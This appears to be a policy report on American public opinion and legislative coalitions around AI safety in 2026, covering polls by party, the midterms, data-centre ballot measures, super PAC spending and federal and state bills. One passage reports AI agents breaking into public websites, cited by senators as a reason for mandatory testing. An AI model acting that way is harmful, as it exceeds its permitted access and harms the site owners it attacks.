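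AP-NORC also asked how important several aims should be to the government. Protecting workers ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control, and most Democrats and most Republicans supported both. About half of all adults rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high ratings to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to do so for preventing environmental harm. People rated each aim separately and could call all of them very important, so the ratings don't necessarily show which aim mattered most to them. A Republican who wanted human control of AI as much as any Democrat could still oppose a slowdown because growth or the lead over China mattered more to them.

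### China

Most adults think staying ahead of China is important, but most choose safety over staying ahead when they have to pick one. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent of adults thought staying ahead of China was important and 81 percent thought safety should come before innovation, Claims Journal reports, so at least half held both views. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, where people had to choose, 73 percent thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

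An earlier Fox News poll found a similar split. Eight in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group preferred caution, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prefer rapid development.

These questions let people choose safety without accepting that China might win. By contrast, a spring 2026 poll for Politico gave Trump voters a choice between putting safety and good regulation first, even if China developed AI faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who identified with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 42 percent chose safety and 42 percent chose speed. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety.

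Trump's own voters are therefore divided over China, and even the MAGA group had no majority for racing. The poll doesn't show whether the MAGA voters who favour speed do so because they fear falling behind or because they are repeating an argument they have heard from Trump. Annenberg's spring survey gives some reason to suspect they are repeating it. Only 4 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China, and 40 percent expected a negative one. The question was ambiguous, because a "negative effect" could mean that America falls behind or that the rivalry gets more dangerous. But people confident that AI would help America win should have found it easy to answer "positive".

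Most Democrats and most Republicans disagree about working with other countries, and such opposing majorities are rare in these polls. In the Fox News poll in May, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. The disagreement matters for extinction risk because a slowdown in one country may achieve little if others don't slow down too.

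But the Republican majority for acting alone may not be very firm. In ARI's survey, also in May, 77 percent of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China, and only 9 percent opposed it. Naming Trump probably helped, since "coordinating with other countries" may bring to mind the United Nations, while his supporters see a Trump deal as America getting its way. A politician seeking Republican support for an international slowdown would do better to describe it as an agreement that Trump negotiates.

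### Who should write the rules

Only 13 percent of Trump voters in Politico's spring poll thought the federal government should stay out of AI and let the market decide, a position Trump's allies often defend. About three quarters wanted the government either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles and let companies work out the details. Those two policies could be very different in practice, because companies could find broad principles easy to follow.

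In the poll, 59 percent of Trump voters said the federal government should set the rules and 24 percent said the states should, compared with 51 and 27 percent of Harris voters. Annenberg's spring survey found the opposite pattern, with 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans wanting the federal government to take the lead. In that survey, 15 percent of each party chose the states.

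Much of that difference comes from unsure respondents, who made up 28 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans in Annenberg's survey. Among those who picked a side, 79 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans chose the federal government. The same calculation for Politico's poll gives 65 percent of Harris voters and 71 percent of Trump voters. Both parties favor federal leadership, and neither clearly favors it more than the other.

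People who chose the federal government may still oppose federal preemption, a national rule that overrides state laws. They may want Congress to lead but California to keep its own law, especially if Congress does nothing. In a May Fox News poll that asked how much responsibility each body should have, 51 percent of voters gave a great deal to the federal government, 54 percent to the tech industry and 39 percent to the states. In an earlier Fox News poll that asked voters to pick one overseer, 28 percent picked the industry, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Most people have probably not thought much about which level of government should regulate AI, and a politician who cites the 59 percent as support for overriding the states is reading too much into it.

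### Ranking the gaps

The last column of the table puts each gap on the scale of the bell-curve model used earlier.

| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit data center construction | 商傳媒, on Reuters/Ipsos | 69% | 43% | 26 | 0.67 |
| AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders, on AP-NORC | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 | 0.67 |
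| Government has done too little on AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | 80% | 58% | 22 | 0.64 |
| Coordinate with other countries | Balara | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 | 0.51 |
| Stricter regulation | International Business Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% | 19 | 0.56 |
| Government is doing too little on AI | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | 86% | 68% | 18 | 0.61 |
| Oppose a local data center | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | 69% | 54% | 15 | 0.40 |
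| Pause AI development | Politico, September | 58%* | 44%* | 14 | 0.35 |
| Federal government should lead | Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | 57% | 47% | 10 | 0.25 |
| Federal government should set the rules | Politico, spring | 51%* | 59%* | −8 | −0.20 |
| Public interest before innovation | Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 | 0.22 |
| Strict regulation | Rutgers | 62% | 57% | 5 | 0.13 |
| Guaranteed off switch | Tech.co, on AIPI | 88% | 83% | 5 | 0.22 |
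| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | 71% | 66% | 5 | 0.14 |
| Don't build until controllable | Tech.co, on AIPI | 84% | 83% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Safety tests before release | Tech.co, on AIPI | 72% | 72% | 0 | 0.00 |

*An asterisk marks Harris and Trump voters. A negative gap means that the Republican side gave the answer more often.*

Republicans and Democrats both want people to stay in control of AI and companies to test it, and the gaps between the parties on those questions are small on either scale. They disagree more about how fast to develop AI, but the two polls on that question conflict too much to show how large the gap is. The main difference on China is that Republicans give more weight to staying ahead, though the issue also divides Republicans.

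Different pollsters produced these figures, so small differences in rank mean little. Comparing answers within one poll avoids that problem. In the Fox News poll, Republican and Democratic voters were about 6 points apart on putting the public interest first and about 20 points apart on coordinating with other countries. If the poll included about 420 people from each party, the margin of error on the 14-point difference between those gaps would be 8 or 9 points, so the difference is probably real.

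Republicans and Democrats give similar answers on whether AI rules should be federal or state, but differ widely on whether the current government has done enough. Their views seem to depend more on which party holds power than on which level of government regulates. If so, the gap in the share saying the government has done "too little" should shrink or even reverse under a Democratic president, while the gap on safety tests should stay near zero.

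## How much AI counts when people vote

Most voters who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct vote on other issues. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

If 27 percent thought extinction was likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI in their top two issues, then about 2 percent thought so and did rank it there. That is about 7 percent of the people who thought extinction was likely, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. Rounding could account for the difference, so people who think AI will probably kill everyone may be no more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

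The title of Jain's article describes these voters as not caring, which is too strong. They could name only two issues, so someone behind on the rent and looking after a sick parent might choose living costs and health care while still being frightened of AI. Others may think no politician can do anything about AI. Some probably said "likely" without believing it, since a person who truly expected everyone to die would have good reason to put that first.

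### Why politicians can ignore a popular opinion

Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with others, especially when they vote. It matters to politicians because an opinion affects an election only if it changes whether people vote or whom they vote for.

A candidate can lose votes by backing a law that most voters support if its opponents are more likely to switch their vote over it. Suppose 60 percent of a district's voters want a strict AI safety law and 20 percent oppose it. If one in a hundred supporters would switch their vote over the law, backing it gains a candidate 0.6 percent of the electorate. If five in a hundred opponents would switch, backing it loses 1 percent. The candidate does better by opposing the law, even before counting any money AI companies might spend on the race.

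AI can quickly come to matter more to voters, though. Jain argues that the danger from AI stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and compares it with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that guaranteed a right to abortion, would be unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it in 2022. In a small example of the same effect, voters in Jain's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI.

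The comparison works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to vote afterwards. For the risk to affect votes, a smaller disaster would have to make extinction seem real. The incidents of summer 2026 might have begun to do this, but no pollster appears to have repeated Jain's question since.

### Which party people trust

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, 20 percent thought Republicans were better on AI and 19 percent thought Democrats were (Washington Times, 2026). Another 33 percent thought neither party was good on it, and 24 percent saw little difference between them.

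The AP-NORC poll in late September found much the same among all adults. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. That leaves roughly 2 in 10 for each party. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better on the issue.

Other autumn polls disagree about who was ahead:

- Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
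- A week later, Democrats had a significant advantage in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.
- In early October, Democrats had a small one in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), though many people were unsure or trusted neither party.

The conflict probably arises because many people have hardly any preference, so small differences in wording or answer options decide which party they pick. Partisan lean doesn't explain it, since Rasmussen's polls tend to show better results for Republicans than other firms' polls do.

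Either party could win votes on AI, because neither has to overcome the other's reputation on the issue. But the gain would be small while so few people base their vote on it.

### Trump's handling of AI

Voters have a clearer opinion of Trump's record on AI, and it is mostly negative. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 57 percent thought he had handled it poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23 percent thought he had handled it well.

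His own party is much less decided. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, has these results:

| Answer (percent) | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's job as president | 37 | 4 | 77 | 32 |
| Approve of his AI policy | 19 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Disapprove of his AI policy | 52 | 86 | 18 | 50 |
| Not sure about his AI policy | 29 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
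| Put safety first on AI | 76 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| Put innovation first on AI | 12 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 13 | 3 | 28 | 9 |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 55 | 63 | 42 | 60 |

The published results of *Trump and AI* don't name a sponsor or a pollster. They describe the method in almost the same words as AIPI's June poll. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used the same format in February for *AI Principles* (2026). One polling firm probably ran all three surveys, and both of its known clients want stronger regulation. The sponsor of *Trump and AI* may want the same, but the shared format is not enough to identify that sponsor.

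A sponsor like that could have chosen "safety or innovation" because safety is easy to pick. That would not as easily explain the gap between what Republicans wanted and what they thought Trump wanted. Seventy-three percent of Republicans put safety first, but only 28 percent thought Trump did, so at least 45 percent put safety first without believing he did. Only 18 percent disapproved of his AI policy, so at least 27 percent wanted safety first, didn't think Trump put it first, and still didn't disapprove.

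Party loyalty probably explains some of this, as does AI's low importance to voters. A voter who cared a lot about AI would be more likely to notice the conflict with Trump and hold it against him. The 42 percent who weren't sure also suggest that many Republicans hadn't heard his position, or weren't persuaded by it, two or three days after he spoke against a slowdown.

Republicans were also divided over Trump's record on China. In a Politico poll described in *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), 55 percent of MAGA Trump voters thought the administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead on AI, compared with 43 percent of his other voters.

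### What voters said in November

At the end of September, 58 percent of registered voters opposed companies building AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported this a few days before the midterms and suggested that such fears could affect the result. But voters who oppose such AI may not base their vote on it. The economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In October, 84 percent of registered voters told Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

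Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives anger about AI data centers some of the credit. Whether it deserves much depends on which poll you look at. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, brings together most of the measures, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds one from NBC in October:

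| Source | What people were rating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lundry, on the NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| Lundry, on the AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial to their vote | About 25% |
| Lundry, on TrueDot | Data centers should be a priority for Washington in 2027 | 10% |
| Jain | AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |
| Reason, on the October NBC poll | AI data centers are the country's most important issue | 3% |
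| Lundry, on TrueDot | Data centers are the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

The high figures come from questions that let people rate many issues as important, and the low figures come from questions that made them choose among issues. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, while 89 percent said the same about the cost of living, 74 percent about the war in Iran and 73 percent about immigration enforcement.

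TrueDot, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationally, also ran an experiment on question wording. It asked a random half of the voters how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote.

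OpenAI, which had an interest in data centers looking unimportant, paid for the survey. But TrueDot assigned people to the two versions at random, and the 24-point difference has a margin of error of only about 4 points before weighting. Many people will evidently say an issue mattered somewhat to their vote when a pollster assumes that it did.

None of these questions separates worry about extinction from other concerns about AI. A voter who feared losing control of AI and one who feared a higher electricity bill could both have told NBC that "AI and data centers" were a major factor.

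The exit polls show that opposition to data centers often did not change people's votes. In the CBS exit poll, majorities of both parties opposed having a data center in their community, though the share was 25 points higher among Democrats (87 percent) than Republicans (62 percent). Among independents, 78 percent were opposed. Most Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

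PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions against data centers won governorships long held by Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points.

Reason, however, reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so opposing them didn't set Democrats apart. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to run these ads. A few famous winners don't show that the issue won votes, especially in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

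NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Hart Research ran the survey for Climate Power, an advocacy group that would welcome the result. The advantage could also reflect a preference for Democrats on most issues that year, and it concerns data centers rather than AI in general.

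### Money for and against regulation

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks behind the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal law to override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The other network, American Public First, campaigns for AI safeguards with money from Anthropic. Both networks support Democrats and Republicans.

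The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for AI regulation.

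Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In a tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, so being a Republican seems to have mattered more than being for or against regulation.

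The networks also spent little where the result was in doubt. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed campaign finance records up to late October. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the analysis found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. When so little of the spending goes to contested races, a win rate is weak evidence of what voters wanted. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, for example, could claim 86 wins in 93 races, but 74 of those wins came in races its candidates were already expected to win, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

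In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White counts nine losses in twelve competitive races for the side that crypto and AI groups supported. Crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million spent, so the result is mainly about crypto.

Voters might have reacted more strongly had they known who was paying to support the candidates. In an April poll for Politico, people were much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. But *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* reports that only 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future.

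### Data centers on the ballot

Nearly all local votes on data centers went against the industry. Lundry counts 47 measures in 10 states, of which the side wanting restrictions won 46. Other trackers count 41 measures, of which it won all but one or two. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters voted to overturn each of four decisions to rezone land for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

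About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, compared with more than 100 million in the 2022 midterms. Many of the places that voted had a measure because residents were already angry about a project, so they may be more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole. Still, the exit polls suggest that opposition is widespread, with about three quarters of voters opposed to a data center in their own community.

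The reasons people give are mostly local and practical. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent said their main worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, 15 percent said strain on the grid, and 13 percent said water use. Another 15 percent said harms from AI, which could include lost jobs and fraud as well as extinction. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also lists electricity rates, water use and job creation as concerns in both parties.

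Researchers disagree about which local concern matters most. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people's views of data centers depend most on whether they expect one to make their community a better place to live. Respondents to the UMass poll mentioned natural resources, land use and utility bills, but also a general distrust of AI and its industry. Distrust of AI is therefore part of the explanation for people's views of data centers, but nothing in these surveys suggests that fear of extinction is a large part.

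New Jersey voters were more opposed to data centers closer to home, which fear of extinction can't easily explain. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which they split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. At least 25 percent of these voters therefore opposed a data center in their town but not data centers nationally. If they were worried about what AI might do to humanity, a distant data center should have bothered them about as much as a local one.

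## Laws and alliances across party lines

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI and none overriding states' own AI rules. Members of both parties had written several safety bills together, but party leaders had not brought them to a vote of the full House or Senate.

Politicians can support the same law for different reasons, so they don't have to share a fear to pass one together. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such bargains "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In an odd example from AI policy, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, proposed in June 2026 that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. Within days Trump was talking about public stakes in them too, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate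 AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Sanders wanted voting shares that could block harmful decisions, while Trump talked about giving the public a piece of a very profitable business.

People who support a bill for different reasons usually want different details in it, which makes their alliance easy to split. A senator who wants AI tested because of foreign hackers may accept secret testing by intelligence agencies. One who thinks the companies could lose control of their systems will probably want the results published. Anyone who wants to defeat the bill can force a vote on whether to publish them.

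### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's main tax and spending bill, which had a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, in the most lopsided vote on AI in Congress, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that removed the clause. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state.

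The Senate was less united than that vote suggests. Blackburn had just agreed to a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who was its main supporter in the Senate, but she dropped the deal because she thought its exceptions for child safety and artists were too weak. The ban was then going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Some of the 99 therefore still wanted to override state laws. Six weeks earlier, almost all House Republicans had voted for a bill they badly wanted that included the ban as one small part.

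Extinction risk had little to do with the opposition to the ban on state AI regulation. Blackburn talked mostly about children online and Tennessee musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and other Republicans objected to the federal government telling states what to do. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep the ban. Fourteen months later, he was one of the Republicans who disagreed when Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, so whether someone takes the danger seriously is evidently separate from whether they want states to regulate it.

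### Votes in the states

Three large states run by Democrats have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Illinois law also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The best evidence of Republican support comes from New York. In June 2025 the RAISE Act passed the state Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 of the 47 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it.

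California was more divided. The state Senate gave SB 53 final approval in September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, in a chamber of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so the opponents were probably mostly Republicans. Legislators had already fought over SB 1047, a much stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and many had presumably picked a side by then. In Illinois, Democrats hold about two thirds of the seats in both chambers and could have passed SB 315 without Republican votes, so its passage is weak evidence of an alliance.

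Republicans in New York were also voting on a bill that was going to pass anyway, so they risked little by supporting it. Utah was a harder test because Republicans hold power there. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, sponsored a bill that would have made the largest developers publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and protecting children. It would also have protected employees who reported problems.

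In February 2026, after the bill had cleared a House committee, White House officials wrote to Utah's Senate leadership that they were "categorically opposed" to it and considered it "unfixable", Axios reported. It didn't become law. Republicans hold about four fifths of the seats in the Utah House, so Democrats couldn't have blocked it. Bills fail for many reasons, especially in a legislature that meets for only 45 days a year, but the White House's opposition seems to have stopped this one. It is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a president's opposition can stop Republicans from passing an AI safety law.

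### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, notes. Four from members of both parties matter most here:

| Bill | Republican and Democratic sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testing bill | Josh Hawley; Richard Blumenthal | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
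| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin; Lori Trahan | Require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Kill switch bill | Nathaniel Moran; Ted Lieu | Require an off switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senate innovation and accountability bill | John Thune; Amy Klobuchar | Build on a bill that a committee approved in the previous Congress (text unpublished in mid-September) |

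The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the strictest on testing. The version the two senators introduced in September 2025 would bar companies that refused to take part from deploying their advanced systems and fine them at least $1 million a day. A year later, the senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley described the bill more mildly to reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

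This cross-party support does not amount to a majority. A bill needs only one Republican and one Democrat to be bipartisan, and the FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Including Obernolte, that is 6 of the 435 members of the House.

The alarm in September didn't change this much. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but without a quick way to do it. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the election, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Republican senators held their regular policy lunch the same week but didn't discuss AI regulation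 in any depth, several of them told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

All four bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and decide which bills get a hearing. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has promised to move bills that both parties support and to require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). In the House, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are starting a caucus on AI safety (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*).

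### Preemption as a bargaining chip

State AI laws remain in force because only Congress can clearly override them. The Constitution puts federal laws above state laws, but a president's order only directs federal officials. A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to hold back some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court could still strike down a particular state law, for example if the law interferes too much with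 trade between states.

In Congress, preempting state laws has become a condition of passing a federal safety law. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That gave Republicans who dislike having fifty sets of rules a reason to accept audits. Many Democrats saw it as giving up existing state laws for a federal one that might be weaker.

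The reaction to the draft shows how hard the trade is to make. On the day it came out, three House Democrats who lead the party's AI commission, including Lieu, said they couldn't support it. The labour federation AFL-CIO, the civil liberties group ACLU and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed its preemption clause. Roll Call reports that the draft didn't have full Republican support either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted preemption but planned to get AI legislation from a committee chairman instead of Obernolte.

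Cantwell's position suggests a trade is still possible. She opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which implies she might accept it in exchange for a strong standard with independent testing. But Scalise may find such a standard too strong, and nobody has yet put a text to a vote that would show whether the two could agree.

### Republicans: speed, security and distrust

Trump leads the Republicans who want to move fast. On 14 September he went further than he had the day before, writing on social media that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson agreed that worries about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and said companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves. He told reporters that with a moratorium, "we will lose our edge to China."

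Their argument is better than the word "hoax" makes it sound. If American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, the most capable AI may end up with an authoritarian government that takes less care with it, and everyone would face the same danger with less ability to do anything about it. Someone could believe this and also think extinction is a real risk. The argument assumes that China wouldn't agree to stop too, and that the lead is large enough to matter.

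Other Republicans worry about what AI could do to national security. Senator Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more oversight and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Tillis, who roughly fits this group, thinks the danger is real but wants the industry to work out the rules first and Congress to write some of them into law afterwards.

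The third group distrusts the companies. Hawley is its best-known senator, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington that also featured Sanders. But distrust doesn't always lead to support for new laws, and it might lead some Republicans to vote against mandatory testing. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, thinks technology executives will write whatever rules Congress passes, and doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

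### Democrats: halt, regulate or compromise

Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a 7 December interview, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers. She compares AI to nuclear power and wants a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology after 1946.

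Most of the other Democrats who have set out plans, including Van Hollen and Cantwell, want strict rules without a general halt. John Hickenlooper of Colorado comes closer to supporting a halt than most of this group, because he would consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He wants to stop AI systems "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them", according to a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). For a Democrat in the middle of the party, this is unusually close to the danger described by people who warn about extinction. But more of his letter is about jobs, energy bills, water and inequality.

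Democrats who put more weight on growth are more willing to compromise. Trahan promoted her draft as a way to meet AI's challenges "without smothering American innovation". Johnson used nearly the same words three months later to argue against burdensome rules. Whitesides thinks there are options between doing nothing and banning AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

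Very few officials in either party talk about extinction. Trump and Johnson have been among the most direct, and they raised it to dismiss it. Supporters of regulation instead mention hacking, blackouts, biological weapons and loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal justified their request for a vote by pointing to AI agents breaking into public websites. Supporters may be choosing these examples for tactical reasons, since a hacked hospital is easier to explain to voters than extinction. Congress could therefore pass a useful safety law without deciding whether AI might cause extinction.

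### A pause

An alliance for a pause is the least likely of the three. Its leading supporters in Congress caucus with the Democrats, who are divided on it, and the Republicans who run the House and the White House reject it. A Republican who supported a pause would anger the president and gain little with voters at home, since Trump's voters were nearly evenly split on it in September.

Slotkin also wants to stop selling advanced chips to China, which could attract Republicans because it would slow China down while American companies paused. That partly answers Johnson's objection, though China makes some AI chips of its own and might catch up anyway. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is open to a verifiable pause if it is "truly global" and includes China, but he thinks such a pause is unlikely.

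Most Republican voters support a halt that lasts only until people can control AI, so Republican politicians may be easier to win over with that kind of halt. A law could ban one dangerous practice, such as the self-improvement that Hickenlooper mentions, until companies pass a specified test. Such a law would be closer to a safety standard than to a general pause.

### Testing and standards

Mandatory AI testing has the best chance of becoming a new federal law with votes from both parties. Several pairs of sponsors already want something like it, and in polls, Republican and Democratic voters support it about equally. Politicians could also support it for different reasons: Young because he is concerned about attacks on the electric grid, Hawley because he distrusts the companies, and Hickenlooper because he fears losing control of AI.

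The sponsors disagree about who should run the tests. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which already runs nuclear weapons laboratories. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department, where the work would be in the open and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Lieu and Moran would give their proposed shutdown power to Homeland Security. The choice affects how much the public learns and how easily a president could weaken the programme. Legislators normally settle such disagreements, though, and preemption is the bigger obstacle.

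Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold up to 56 seats in the new Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans. Hawley, Young, Thune and Cruz have each worked on AI legislation or asked for more oversight, but the four have never all backed the same bill, and Cruz and Thune want much lighter regulation than Hawley does.

### Protecting state laws

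The alliance to protect state laws has the strongest record and also the easiest task. Supporters of a pause or mandatory testing have to get a bill through Congress, whereas the alliance only has to block bills that would override state laws, which 41 senators can do.

The Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah both want states to keep the power to regulate AI. Polls are less useful on this issue, since few voters seem to have a firm view on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

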